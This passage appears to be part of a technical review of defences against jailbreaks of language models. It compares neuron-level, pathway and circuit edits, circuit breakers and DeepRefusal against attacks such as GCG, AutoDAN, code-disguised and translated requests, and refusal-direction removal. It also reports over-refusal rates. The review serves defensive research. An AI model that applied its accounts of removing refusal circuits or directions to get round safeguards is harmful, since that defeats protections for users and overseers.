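The random mask is a weak control here, because training so few random connections may not be enough to teach the model anything. In CKU's test on Llama 2, training could change about a fifth of the feed-forward neurons in the chosen layers, and which neurons were chosen made much less difference. GCG succeeded 1.20% of the time when the neurons were chosen with SNIP and 2.16% when they were chosen at random. If the researchers used their usual set of 417 test prompts, that is 5 successes against 9.

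Wang and colleagues also restricted JPU to different layers and tested it on three of the six jailbreak methods.

| Layers trained | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | JailBroken | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0–10) | 10.51% | 36.67% | 4.17% | 23.05% |
| Middle (11–20) | 1.22% | 24.92% | 15.97% | 13.08% |
| Last four | 3.58% | 17.66% | 18.75% | 10.78% |
| Middle to last | 0.08% | 12.51% | 3.19% | 6.54% |

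The averages, which favour late layers over early ones, depend almost entirely on two methods, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM. They match averages weighted by each method's number of prompt templates (481 for GPTFuzzer, 475 for ReNeLLM and 24 for JailBroken). The 0.08% is probably a misprint for 0.8%, which would give the published average. With that correction and equal weights, the averages would be about 17%, 14%, 13% and 5.5%. Against JailBroken, training the first layers worked nearly as well as the full method, which conflicts with the researchers' view that jailbreak paths have not yet formed in those layers.

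Training from the middle to the last layer gave the best results in every column. This supports editing many layers, but not necessarily editing a path, because this version also covered more layers, and probably more connections, than the middle-only or last-only version.

Research on unlearning gives another reason for caution about what a successful mask proves. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people. Training on each group of profiles could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights assigned to that group, so the researchers knew where the details were stored. Current unlearning methods located those weights poorly, even when the model's answers suggested that it had forgotten, and attacks could recover the details. When given the correct location, a simple gradient method erased the details much more robustly.

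By contrast, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters. Knowing the right location can help, but good results do not prove that a method has found it. JPU's mask could work because it selects connections through which refusal is easy to teach, even if jailbreaks do not depend on them.

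Wang and colleagues also compared the neurons behind jailbreaks with those behind plain harmful requests. The two sets overlapped less after JPU training than after Eraser, which the researchers take as a sign that JPU had corrected the jailbreak paths. However, they had also taken low overlap in the middle layers as a sign that Eraser had failed. They measured that earlier overlap with SNIP rather than path tracing, so the two readings do not strictly contradict each other, but overlap alone does not show whether a model is repaired or vulnerable.

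### How closely the tests resemble the training

The mixed test combines 1,481 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful questions from AdvBench. JPU's training prompts use questions from the same 50, and five of the six jailbreak methods in the test were also used in training. Wang and colleagues kept the training templates separate and say there is no overlap, because they test complete prompts rather than bare questions. This rules out exact copies, but some test prompts may still closely resemble training prompts. JailBroken, the only method not used in training, accounts for 1.6% of the test templates.

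JPU's advantage over CKU shrinks when the questions are reworded. On Llama 2, AutoDAN succeeded on 3.46% of AdvBench questions against JPU and 6.54% against CKU. On reworded questions about the same topics, the rates were 11.59% and 12.71%.

JPU did better against an attack that changes how the model samples words instead of disguising the request. JPU was not trained on this attack, which also used a different set of questions. The attack's success rate fell from 19% to 1% on Llama 2 and from 17% to 4% on Llama 3, which is good evidence that the training carries over to some new attacks.

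The most useful test of transfer comes from an experiment on refreshing the examples. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 only on jailbreaks that disguise requests as code, then also tested it on two jailbreak methods of another type.

| Test attack | Unedited model | Fixed code examples | Refreshed code examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon (code) | 66.0% | 15.2% | 1.7% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 63.7% | 33.1% | 30.0% |
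| GPTFuzzer | 16.4% | 13.2% | 0.6% |

Refreshing the examples made a large difference for CodeChameleon and GPTFuzzer but hardly any for AutoDAN-Turbo, which still succeeded on 30% of requests. Adding the other types of jailbreak to training reduced that to 12.7%. The mixed average barely reflects this weakness because only 9 of the 1,481 templates come from AutoDAN-Turbo.

Wang and colleagues did not report testing JPU against an attack designed with knowledge of it. This is an important omission because, by their own account, Eraser fails when jailbreaks get around the parameters it edited.

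## Strengthening the pathways that carry refusal

TraceRouter and JPU start by looking for the routes to a harmful answer. Two studies from the second half of 2026 instead look for the neurons that produce refusals, and train only those. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao and colleagues use these neurons to extend refusals from English to languages in which models are less safe. In SafeEvo, Yu and colleagues look for them in models that have not yet had safety training.

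### Finding pathways in ten languages

Safety training uses mostly English text, and models refuse harmful requests less reliably in other languages. Unedited Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of AdvBench requests in English, 40.1% in Bengali and 48.6% in Swahili. A model may understand a language well enough to answer general questions in it and still fail to refuse. Miao and colleagues suggest that harmful requests in these languages often do not reach the neurons that trigger refusal.

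To find those neurons, they pair 802 jailbreak prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers, in English and nine other languages. In each layer, they take the 3% of feed-forward neurons that contribute most to the refusals, as measured by gradients and activations, and drop any that are also in the top 3% for ordinary answers. They then apply the two tests for links between adjacent layers to the remaining safety neurons, checking whether neurons fire together and whether a change in one passes to the other.

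The second test compares the effect of editing a safety neuron with the effect of editing random ones. Suppose the random edits move a neuron in the next layer by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the edit to the safety neuron moves it by 0.12. That is four standard deviations above the random average, which exceeds the threshold of two. The movement must also be at least 5% of the next-layer neuron's usual activation. If that activation is 2, the movement is 6% of it, so the link counts.

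The test for firing together is more lenient. Both neurons must fire on at least 3% of harmful prompts, with a correlation of at least 0.02 that is statistically significant at the 5% level. If Gemma-2-9B's 9,053 safety neurons were spread evenly over its 42 layers, each would have about 430 possible partners in the adjacent layers, and about 20 of those would reach the 5% level by chance. The paper mentions no correction for these chance links. The correlation must also be stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, which removes some of them. The paper defines this last threshold as a difference of 1.5 between the two correlations, which would require them to be strongly opposite. Elsewhere it calls the threshold a ratio, which is more plausible.

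To check that the pathways matter, the researchers replaced the activations of pathway neurons with their averages on harmless prompts. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) averaged over non-English languages. AdvBench-x is a translation of AdvBench.

| Model and test | Unedited | Random neurons replaced | Pathway replaced | Only the part shared with English replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
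| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.41% | 34.25% | 60.29% | 52.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.93% | 41.17% | 61.17% | 53.68% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.54% | 32.67% | 82.71% | 91.67% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.87% | 45.08% | 77.36% | 79.02% |

The pathway neurons clearly matter for refusal, and a stricter comparison with equally important neurons in Qwen3 also supported this. Oddly, replacing only the shared part of the pathway in Qwen3 did more damage than replacing the whole pathway. Some of the pathway's other neurons may support harmful answers, or the larger edit may have made the answers less coherent and therefore less often harmful.

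The exact set of pathways seems to matter less. Raising the specificity threshold on Qwen3 from 1.5 to 2 selected pathways that had an overlap of only 0.41 with the original set. Replacing these new pathways still raised the attack success rate to 77.2%, compared with 79.4% for the original set.

### Training the English pathway

To build the defence, Miao and colleagues translate harmful requests and refusals from English into the other languages and fine-tune the model on all of them. They update only the weights of neurons on the English pathway, which make up 0.46% to 0.71% of the model.

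They explain why this should help with a first-order approximation. Let g_E and g_w be the gradients of the safety loss in English and in a weaker language, restricted to the weights that both pathways share. One training step with learning rate η changes the loss in the weaker language by about

ΔL_w ≈ −η (g_w · g_E + α ‖g_w‖²)

where α is the weight given to the weaker language's own examples. The first term reduces the loss if the two gradients point in similar directions. The second always reduces it, because it comes from training directly on that language. The algebra is sound, but the same formula would hold for any set of weights, so it does not show that the weights need to lie on a path.

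The next table averages ASR over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. MPO is a preference method designed for multilingual safety. The shared-neuron method from *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains attention neurons that matter for refusal in English, without tracing links between layers.

| Model and test | Unedited | DPO | MPO | Shared neurons | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
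| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.80% | 2.89% | 2.19% | 1.00% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.32% | 11.49% | 7.36% | 3.30% | 2.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 24.39% | 6.91% | 3.11% | 1.81% | 1.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 34.92% | 17.08% | 6.22% | 5.27% | 4.58% |

The improvement was largest where the unedited model was weakest. On AdvBench-x, ASR for Llama fell from 40.12% to 2.12% in Bengali and from 48.56% to 1.35% in Swahili. On MultiJail, it fell from 49.52% to 10.79% in Bengali and from 37.78% to 5.71% in Swahili.

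However, measurements in these languages are less reliable than in English. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a second automatic judge agreed with it on 97% of English answers but only 67% of Bengali and 65% of Swahili ones. The large drops are probably real, since the trained models beat the unedited ones under both judges, but differences of a point or two between methods could be due to the choice of judge.

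Refusals also spread to languages missing from the training data. The researchers left out one language at a time and tested Gemma on it. Averaged over five such languages, the AdvBench-x rate dropped from 3.66% to 0.66%, and the MultiJail rate dropped from 10.10% to 3.87%. Bengali remained the least safe of the five on MultiJail, at 7.30%, down from 13.02%. These results are good evidence that refusal transfers between languages, but not that the transfer requires a pathway-level method. In the same kind of test on Llama, Zhang and colleagues' neuron-level method reduced ASR in the left-out languages by more than three quarters on average.

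Scores on multilingual mathematics and knowledge tests barely changed. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. On the test's 250 safe questions, Qwen3's refusals rose from 4 to 14, which is unlikely to be chance. XSTest is in English, so its results are weak evidence about over-refusal in Bengali or Swahili. The multilingual check used only knowledge questions, which few models would refuse.

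### Pathway neurons or all safety neurons

The most direct way to test whether tracing helps is to compare training all the safety neurons with training only those on pathways, using the same data. The pathway neurons are a subset of the safety neurons, so any benefit from selecting them would come from leaving the other safety neurons untrained.

| Neurons trained | Gemma-2: number | AdvBench-x | MultiJail | Qwen3: number | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
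|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.80% | 12.32% | – | 22.79% | 15.17% |
| All safety neurons | 9,053 | 0.23% | 2.86% | 7,050 | 5.51% | 23.67% |
| Linked by firing together | 3,923 | 0.27% | 2.54% | 4,773 | 6.05% | 23.49% |
| Linked by passing on changes | 108 | 0.62% | 3.24% | 1,812 | 5.45% | 23.88% |
| Linked in either way | 3,971 | 0.19% | 2.29% | 5,038 | 1.82% | 8.29% |

On Gemma, the difference is tiny. The pathway result of 0.19% matches the five-language average in the previous table, which covers about 2,600 AdvBench-x requests. With that many requests, 0.19% is 5 successful attacks and 0.23% is 6. Training the 108 neurons that pass on changes had already achieved most of the improvement.

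The case for pathways therefore rests on Qwen3, where the gap is large but hard to explain. Adding 265 neurons to the 4,773 that fire together reduced ASR on MultiJail from 23.49% to 8.29%. Training random neurons, using LoRA and fine-tuning the whole model all left it between 24% and 27%, close to the result for the 4,773 neurons alone. The extra 265 could be unusually important. But the paper reports only one result per method, taken from the best-performing checkpoint of each training run, so the gap needs to be reproduced with several seeds before it counts as strong evidence.

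The scores for the unedited Qwen3 also differ between the two comparisons. In this one they are 22.79% on AdvBench-x and 15.17% on MultiJail, so three of the four trained versions look less safe on MultiJail than the original. In the comparison with LoRA they are 14.42% and 28.11%, and all the trained versions improve on them. The paper lists ten languages for one comparison and twelve for the other, which could explain some of the difference, but the pathway method has the same scores in both, 1.82% and 8.29%. The two unedited scores in the first comparison may have been swapped.

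The choice of neurons also matters more in some models than in others. In Llama, training random neurons achieved 96% of the pathway method's reduction on AdvBench-x and 85% of its reduction on MultiJail. In Qwen3, training random neurons achieved 60% of the reduction on AdvBench-x but only 6% on MultiJail. In Llama, LoRA did slightly better than the pathway method on AdvBench-x (0.69% against 0.88%) and slightly worse on MultiJail (5.94% against 4.97%).

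The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is weaker than it looks. For Llama, five of the eight scores that both papers report for the shared-neuron method are identical. The other three are higher in the pathway paper by exactly 0.30, 3.00 and 4.00 points, which looks more like copying errors than new runs. With the original scores, the shared-neuron method averages 0.29% on AdvBench-x and 3.41% on MultiJail over English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, compared with 0.92% and 4.30% for the pathway method.

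Each paper also reports results over a wider range of languages:

| Model | Pathway, AdvBench-x | Shared neurons, AdvBench-x | Pathway, MultiJail | Shared neurons, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.24% | 0.33% | 2.54% | 1.59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82% | 1.13% | 8.29% | 8.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88% | 0.22% | 4.97% | 2.22% |

The neuron-level method has the lower ASR in four of the six comparisons. The languages and unedited scores differ between the papers, so this does not prove that the method is better, but the published results show no clear advantage for pathways over well-chosen neurons.

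### Learning a circuit with on/off switches

Yu and colleagues avoid testing links one by one. SafeEvo gives every row of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer a trainable number q, which acts as a switch:

m = 1 if σ(q) > 0.5, and m = 0 otherwise

where σ squeezes q into the range from 0 to 1. Llama-3-8B has about a million such rows. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training changes only the switches, using the loss

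L = L_refuse(m) + L_comply(1 − m) + λ Σ average σ(q)

The first term rewards refusals from the rows left on, the second rewards harmful answers from the remaining rows, and the third rewards a small circuit (the sum runs over the matrices). Attention stays intact throughout.

A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the researchers run the model with the hard value of m but calculate gradients as if m were σ(q), a trick called the straight-through estimator. Without it, the circuit could rely on neurons that are half on, and rounding the switches would then turn those neurons fully on or off. In *SafeSeek*, an earlier version of the approach, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed the circuit from a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B. This raised ASR from 0.8% to 96.9% when they had trained the switches with the estimator, but only to 21.1% when they had trained them without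 it.

SafeEvo trains its switches for 50 updates on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the removal tests, it keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring rows (10,376 in Llama), so the circuit is small partly because of that choice.

The three full models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests from another dataset, BeaverTails. With only the circuit (less than 1% of the model) switched on, all three refused every request, and with only the remaining rows on, they refused none.

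The isolated circuits were tested only on harmful requests. A circuit that refuses every input would also score 100%, and the loss doesn't penalize this because it includes no harmless requests. The rows may therefore include those needed to write a refusal but not those needed to decide when to refuse. Testing the circuits on a few dozen harmless questions would help settle this.

Removing the circuit is a better test, because the rest of the model has to keep working. The test used 159 HarmBench requests and compared each circuit with one random set that had the same number of rows in every matrix.

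| Model | ASR, full model | ASR, random rows removed | ASR, circuit removed | Refusals, full model | Refusals, random rows removed | Refusals, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.43% | 49.06% | 91.19% | 55.35% | 37.74% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.70% | 64.15% | 88.68% | 61.01% | 22.64% | 0.63% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.14% | 35.22% | 88.05% | 35.85% | 42.14% | 0.63% |

In Llama and Mistral, the effect is specific to the circuit. In Qwen, removing random rows accounted for more than half of the rise in ASR. Refusal in that model therefore seems easy to disrupt, though a single random set gives only a rough idea of how easy.

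### Does refusal exist before safety training?

Yu and colleagues conclude that weak refusal circuits are already present in models that have only been pre-trained. The evidence for this comes from two models, because the Mistral model in the table is the instruction-tuned version. They used that version because the pre-trained one did not follow the prompt format reliably.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected neurons by how differently they respond to contrasting prompts. Setting 0.1% of feed-forward activations to zero cut refusals by more than half in instruction-tuned models. It did not change refusal in pre-trained models, even though the method found neurons with similar activation differences in them. The paper concludes that refusal takes shape during fine-tuning.

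The methods differ enough for both results to hold. Pre-trained models refuse some requests, perhaps because their training text contains refusals, so some of their neurons must contribute to refusal. But choosing among a million switches is a form of training. SafeEvo's isolated circuits refused far more often than the models they came from, which suggests that the search partly created the refusal behaviour instead of only locating it. The removal test is less open to this objection, although the loss also trained the remaining rows to give harmful answers.

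### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Separate SafeEvo searches on the same model found circuits with an average overlap (IoU) of only 0.26. At that overlap, two circuits of 10,000 rows share about 4,100 rows, while two chosen at random would share about 100. The overlap is far above chance, but most rows still differ. Yu and colleagues suspect that the shared rows handle basic language skills. With only 50 updates, some of the difference could come from rows with nearly equal scores that fall just above or below the cut-off.

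Independent evidence supports the main point. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) looked for rows that promote compliance, so that setting them to zero makes a model refuse. Two scoring methods chose sets of rows with an overlap of only 0.03 to 0.06, yet zeroing either set could produce refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing one method's rows raised refusal of harmful requests about crime to 92.6%, while zeroing random rows from the same layers raised it to only 26.4% on average. However, the edits also raised over-refusal on a hard set of harmless prompts from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 22 to 34 points.

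The same pattern appears outside safety. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that need two facts, such as naming the villain who opposes the hero of a film. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question could change the answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits in small networks that each reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly.

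A circuit that can produce refusals may not be the only one. This is not necessarily a problem for a method that strengthens refusal, since one good circuit may be enough. It matters more for a method that has to block every route to a harmful answer.

Yu and colleagues also tracked a circuit through the safety training of Llama-3-8B, starting the search at each checkpoint from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints, and the original circuit's overlap with later ones was about 0.6. They suggest that this drift explains the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability during safety training, because changes to refusal also alter weights that other tasks need.

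The drift is uncertain because every new search also trains the switches further, so the circuit might have changed even if the model had not. Repeating the continued search on a single checkpoint would show how much of the drift comes from the search, but the researchers compared the continued search only with searches from scratch.

### Training only the circuit

The practical use of SafeEvo is to restrict safety training to the circuit. Ordinary LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to each weight matrix W. Yu and colleagues multiply this by the switches:

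W′ = W + M B A

where M is a diagonal matrix with the switches m on its diagonal. Rows outside the circuit stay exactly as they were. For Qwen and Mistral, they trained smaller circuits than the ones in the removal tests (3,594 and 5,724 rows), so the removal results apply directly only to Llama's.

They compared this with ordinary LoRA, an equal number of randomly chosen rows, and their own version of SN-Tune, which trains safety neurons. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, then over-refusal on XSTest.

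| Model and training | Unedited | Ordinary LoRA | Random rows | Safety neurons | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 50.31% / 0.8% | 16.98% / 18.8% | 18.87% / 2.8% | 0.00% / 86.4% | 5.66% / 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 50.31% / 0.8% | 16.98% / 2.8% | 6.92% / 3.6% | – | 0.63% / 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 33.96% / 5.2% | 0.63% / 28.4% | 20.75% / 5.6% | 4.40% / 42.0% | 6.92% / 6.8% |
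| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 33.96% / 5.2% | 0.00% / 34.8% | 0.00% / 8.0% | – | 0.00% / 17.6% |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 39.62% / 0.8% | 0.63% / 7.6% | 9.43% / 5.2% | 5.03% / 25.6% | 2.52% / 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 39.62% / 0.8% | 16.35% / 4.8% | 37.74% / 2.0% | – | 7.55% / 5.6% |

In Llama, circuit training gave the best balance by a wide margin. It also kept the mathematics score at 48.9%, close to the original 50.3%, while training safety neurons lowered it to 31.5%. In Qwen with DPO, however, training random rows stopped just as many attacks as circuit training and caused less than half as much over-refusal, so the benefit there came from changing few weights rather than from selecting particular ones.

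The 86.4% over-refusal is a poor guide to what neuron tuning can do. SN-Tune's developers used 50 refusals and a single pass, and found that ten passes ruined Llama 2's general ability. Yu and colleagues gave it the same supervised training as the other methods, which meant 16 passes over about 5,000 refusals, with no helpful answers to harmless prompts. Behrouzi and colleagues include such answers when they train safety neurons, to avoid blanket refusal. The result does show that circuit training copes better with one-sided data, but not that neuron tuning has to cause over-refusal. The two methods also trained different parts of the network, since SN-Tune's neurons include many in attention.

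The comparison with random rows is more careful. With four supervised training runs per method, ASR averaged 5.48% for the circuit and 20.28% for random rows in Llama, 11.32% and 19.81% in Qwen, and 5.35% and 12.58% in Mistral. In Llama, the worst circuit run (8.81%) had a lower ASR than the best of 18 random runs (11.32%). The circuit runs differed only in training seed, so they don't test whether the different circuits found by new searches work equally well.

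Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, also restrict weight changes to a circuit, which they find with a gradient-based estimate. They train one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, then add the difference between the copies to the original weights. As a control, they make the same kind of edit to the same matrices without restricting it to the circuit. As with SafeEvo, the benefit of the circuit depends on the setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, both edited models refused about 85% of harmful requests about crime, but restricting the edit to the circuit reduced refusals of harmless ones from 15.4% to 2.6%. For sexual content, both refused about 64% of harmful requests, and the restriction raised refusals of harmless ones from 3.8% to 7.2%.

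### Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones

The next table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to XSTest's 200 unsafe questions.

| Model | Unedited | LoRA, supervised | Circuit, supervised | LoRA, DPO | Circuit, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 1.0% | 36.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0% | 40.0% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 21.5% |

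Circuit training did worse than ordinary LoRA in four of the six comparisons. The supervised Llama, which had only 1.6% over-refusal, learned to refuse plainly harmful requests but still gave harmful answers to most of XSTest's unsafe questions. Its ASR fell from about 50% to 6% on HarmBench, but by only 2.5 points, or 5 questions out of 200, on the unsafe XSTest questions. Its low over-refusal may be partly because training hardly changed how it responds to questions of this kind, safe or unsafe.

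Neither SafeEvo nor the pathway study tested optimised jailbreaks. SafeEvo used harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench without an attack method, and Miao and colleagues used translated requests. Translation can work as a jailbreak, but their training data was largely translated harmful requests, so the test resembled the training. Both studies mainly measured how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is only part of resisting an attack. Kasliwal and colleagues came a little closer by testing 500 prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B refused 32.0% of these before the edit for crime and 83.8% after it, but the prompts were fixed in advance.

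Concentrating safety training in less than 1% of a model might also make refusal easier to remove for an attacker who has the weights. Yu and colleagues did not measure how easily the strengthened refusals can be removed, because they removed circuits only from models that had not yet undergone their circuit training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains refusal to depend on several independent pathways, so that it survives the loss of one.

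## Defences that act at many layers without tracing a path

Path-level edits change many layers at once, so their gains may come from covering more of the network rather than from tracing a path. Suppose layers 5, 15 and 25 each add one unit of a harmful signal to the residual stream. Removing the signal only after layer 10 leaves the two units added by layers 15 and 25, while removing it after every layer leaves none. Removing it after every layer doesn't require knowing whether layer 5 influences layer 15. If such an edit protects a model as well as an edit to a traced path does, the tracing is unnecessary.

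### Circuit breakers

Several studies of path-level methods use circuit breakers as a baseline. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Despite its name, it does not look for a circuit in the network. The paper cites the GPT-2 study that removed 12 edges as an example of how work on harmful circuits has proved insufficient.

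They train the model with LoRA and compare its activations with those of a frozen copy of the original, using layers 10 and 20. With h for the original activation and h′ for the new one, the losses are

max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful answers

‖h′ − h‖ on ordinary text

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss on harmful answers reaches zero once the activations are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. A model that starts to write a harmful answer then loses the activations it needs to continue, and may refuse or produce nonsense.

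Circuit breakers reduced average attack success across ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B, with little loss of general ability. Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping its answer whenever a small classifier detected harm in one layer's activations. Across five of the conditions, this reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. Monitoring a single layer therefore achieved most of the reduction, although no attack in this test targeted the classifier.

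Later evaluations were less favourable. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that about half of automated attacks spread over several messages still succeeded. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) bypassed the defence on every request in a stronger test with full access to the model, though they also defeated three undefended models in the same test.

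Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained circuit breakers on eight models using the published settings. The defended Qwen2.5-7B behaved almost exactly like the undefended model under four of five attacks. A search for better settings raised its overall score from 0.46 to 0.76 out of 1, so training with the published settings was probably too weak for that model. The defended Mistral-7B gave very few harmful answers, but 38% of its responses were incoherent.

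### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, cover more of the network's depth. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at random places during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway:

h′ = h − Q M r̂r̂ᵀh

Q is drawn once per layer and is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. M follows the same rule but is drawn separately for each token in the layer. After training, the model runs without any removal.

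With the default p = 0.5, Q selects about 16 of 32 layers each time, and nearly always between 10 and 22. Any one token loses the direction in about half of those, or 8 layers. This destroys most of the signal, because each removal from the residual stream deletes everything that earlier layers wrote along r̂, leaving just what the model writes after the last removal. Each layer has a 25% chance of a removal at a given token, so an average of (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3 layers come after the last removal. To refuse, the model has to write the direction again in those layers or signal refusal in another way.

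Xie and colleagues also train the model on partly written harmful answers, which it must break off with a refusal. The table gives attack success and over-refusal for Llama-3-8B. "Refusals with prefixes" uses the same data as DeepRefusal but never removes the direction, so it is the fairest comparison.

| Training | Requests disguised as code | GCG | Prefill | Refusal direction removed | Over-refusal |
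|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% | – |
| Refusals | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 39.5% |
| Refusals with prefixes | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 16.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 28.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 29.0% |

Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's activations that make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) makes these changes at the token embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, without tracing a path.

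Removing the direction during training clearly helped against three of the four attacks, and the prefixes account for the protection against prefills. But over-refusal increased, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, the lowest in the comparison. DeepRefusal was less reliable on other models. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, and attacks that removed the refusal direction from the trained Llama 2 succeeded 36.9% of the time.

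Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers reduced Llama-3-8B's score on grade-school mathematics from 75.4% to 42.8%, a drop they attribute to nonsense answers. But the two scores they give for Llama with circuit breakers, 58.82% on MMLU and 42.84% on mathematics, are identical to those for Mistral, so the reported drop probably comes from a copying error.

### Depth, directions and redundancy

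Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama-3-8B. The second column below is calculated from the formula, with all 32 layers counted for a token that is never removed.

| p | Layers after the last removal, average | Attack success, direction removed | Attack success, code | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 77.7% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 27 | 79.7% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 73.5% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
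| 0.5 | 3 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

The model resisted the removal attack only when it had very few layers left in which to rebuild the signal. A far lower p was enough to protect against disguised requests. But a higher p affects more tokens as well as more layers, so the sweep does not isolate the effect of depth. Xie and colleagues did not report a version that removes the direction at one fixed layer, which would have been a useful control.

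When each layer had its own refusal direction, the removal attack succeeded 77.4% of the time, as often as when training included no removal. This version covered just as much depth as the standard one, so covering many layers was not enough without the right direction. The standard version also has an advantage in this test, because it trains on nearly the same manipulation that the attack uses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, object more generally that removing a single direction makes a model comply directly, while real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code and other indirect forms.

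*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports an independent test on five models and six attacks, three of which optimised their prompts against each defended model. DeepRefusal again beat training on prefixes alone, with average attack success of 3.3% compared with 11.1%, but it did no better than latent adversarial training, at 2.1%. The highest attack success against DeepRefusal was 26%, on Gemma-2-9B, from an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request.

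The paper's own method averaged 1.6%. It finds a refusal direction, removes it at every layer and token, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds a new direction and repeats the training with that direction and all earlier ones removed, for ten rounds. The paper calls the results independent pathways, but it doesn't trace any connections between layers.

A control version removed only the newest direction in each round. Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B then raised attack success to 97% for the control but only 1% for the full method. Both versions acted at every layer during training, so depth cannot explain the difference. A possible explanation is that the full method forced the model to build spare ways of refusing, which also requires no tracing.

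### Disturbing one layer at a time

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, measured how easily a disturbance at a single layer disrupts refusal. They take a random vector δ, rescale it to match the activation h, and add it while the model writes its answer:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

h′ = h + δ′

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. Gu and colleagues describe such perturbations as minor, but a perturbation with the same number of entries, mean and standard deviation as the activation also has the same length. The relative change ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖ is therefore exactly 1.

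They sent 100 harmful requests to each of 12 models, disturbing one layer at a time. The table shows attack success for four chat models.

| Model | No disturbance | Weakest single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The last column overstates the danger of any one disturbance, because the attacker gets a separate attempt at every layer. The judge agreed with people on only 79 of 100 answers, and its false alarms also add up over those attempts. The weakest-layer figures are more informative, but they depend on the random vector. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 42%, 56% and 65% with three different seeds.

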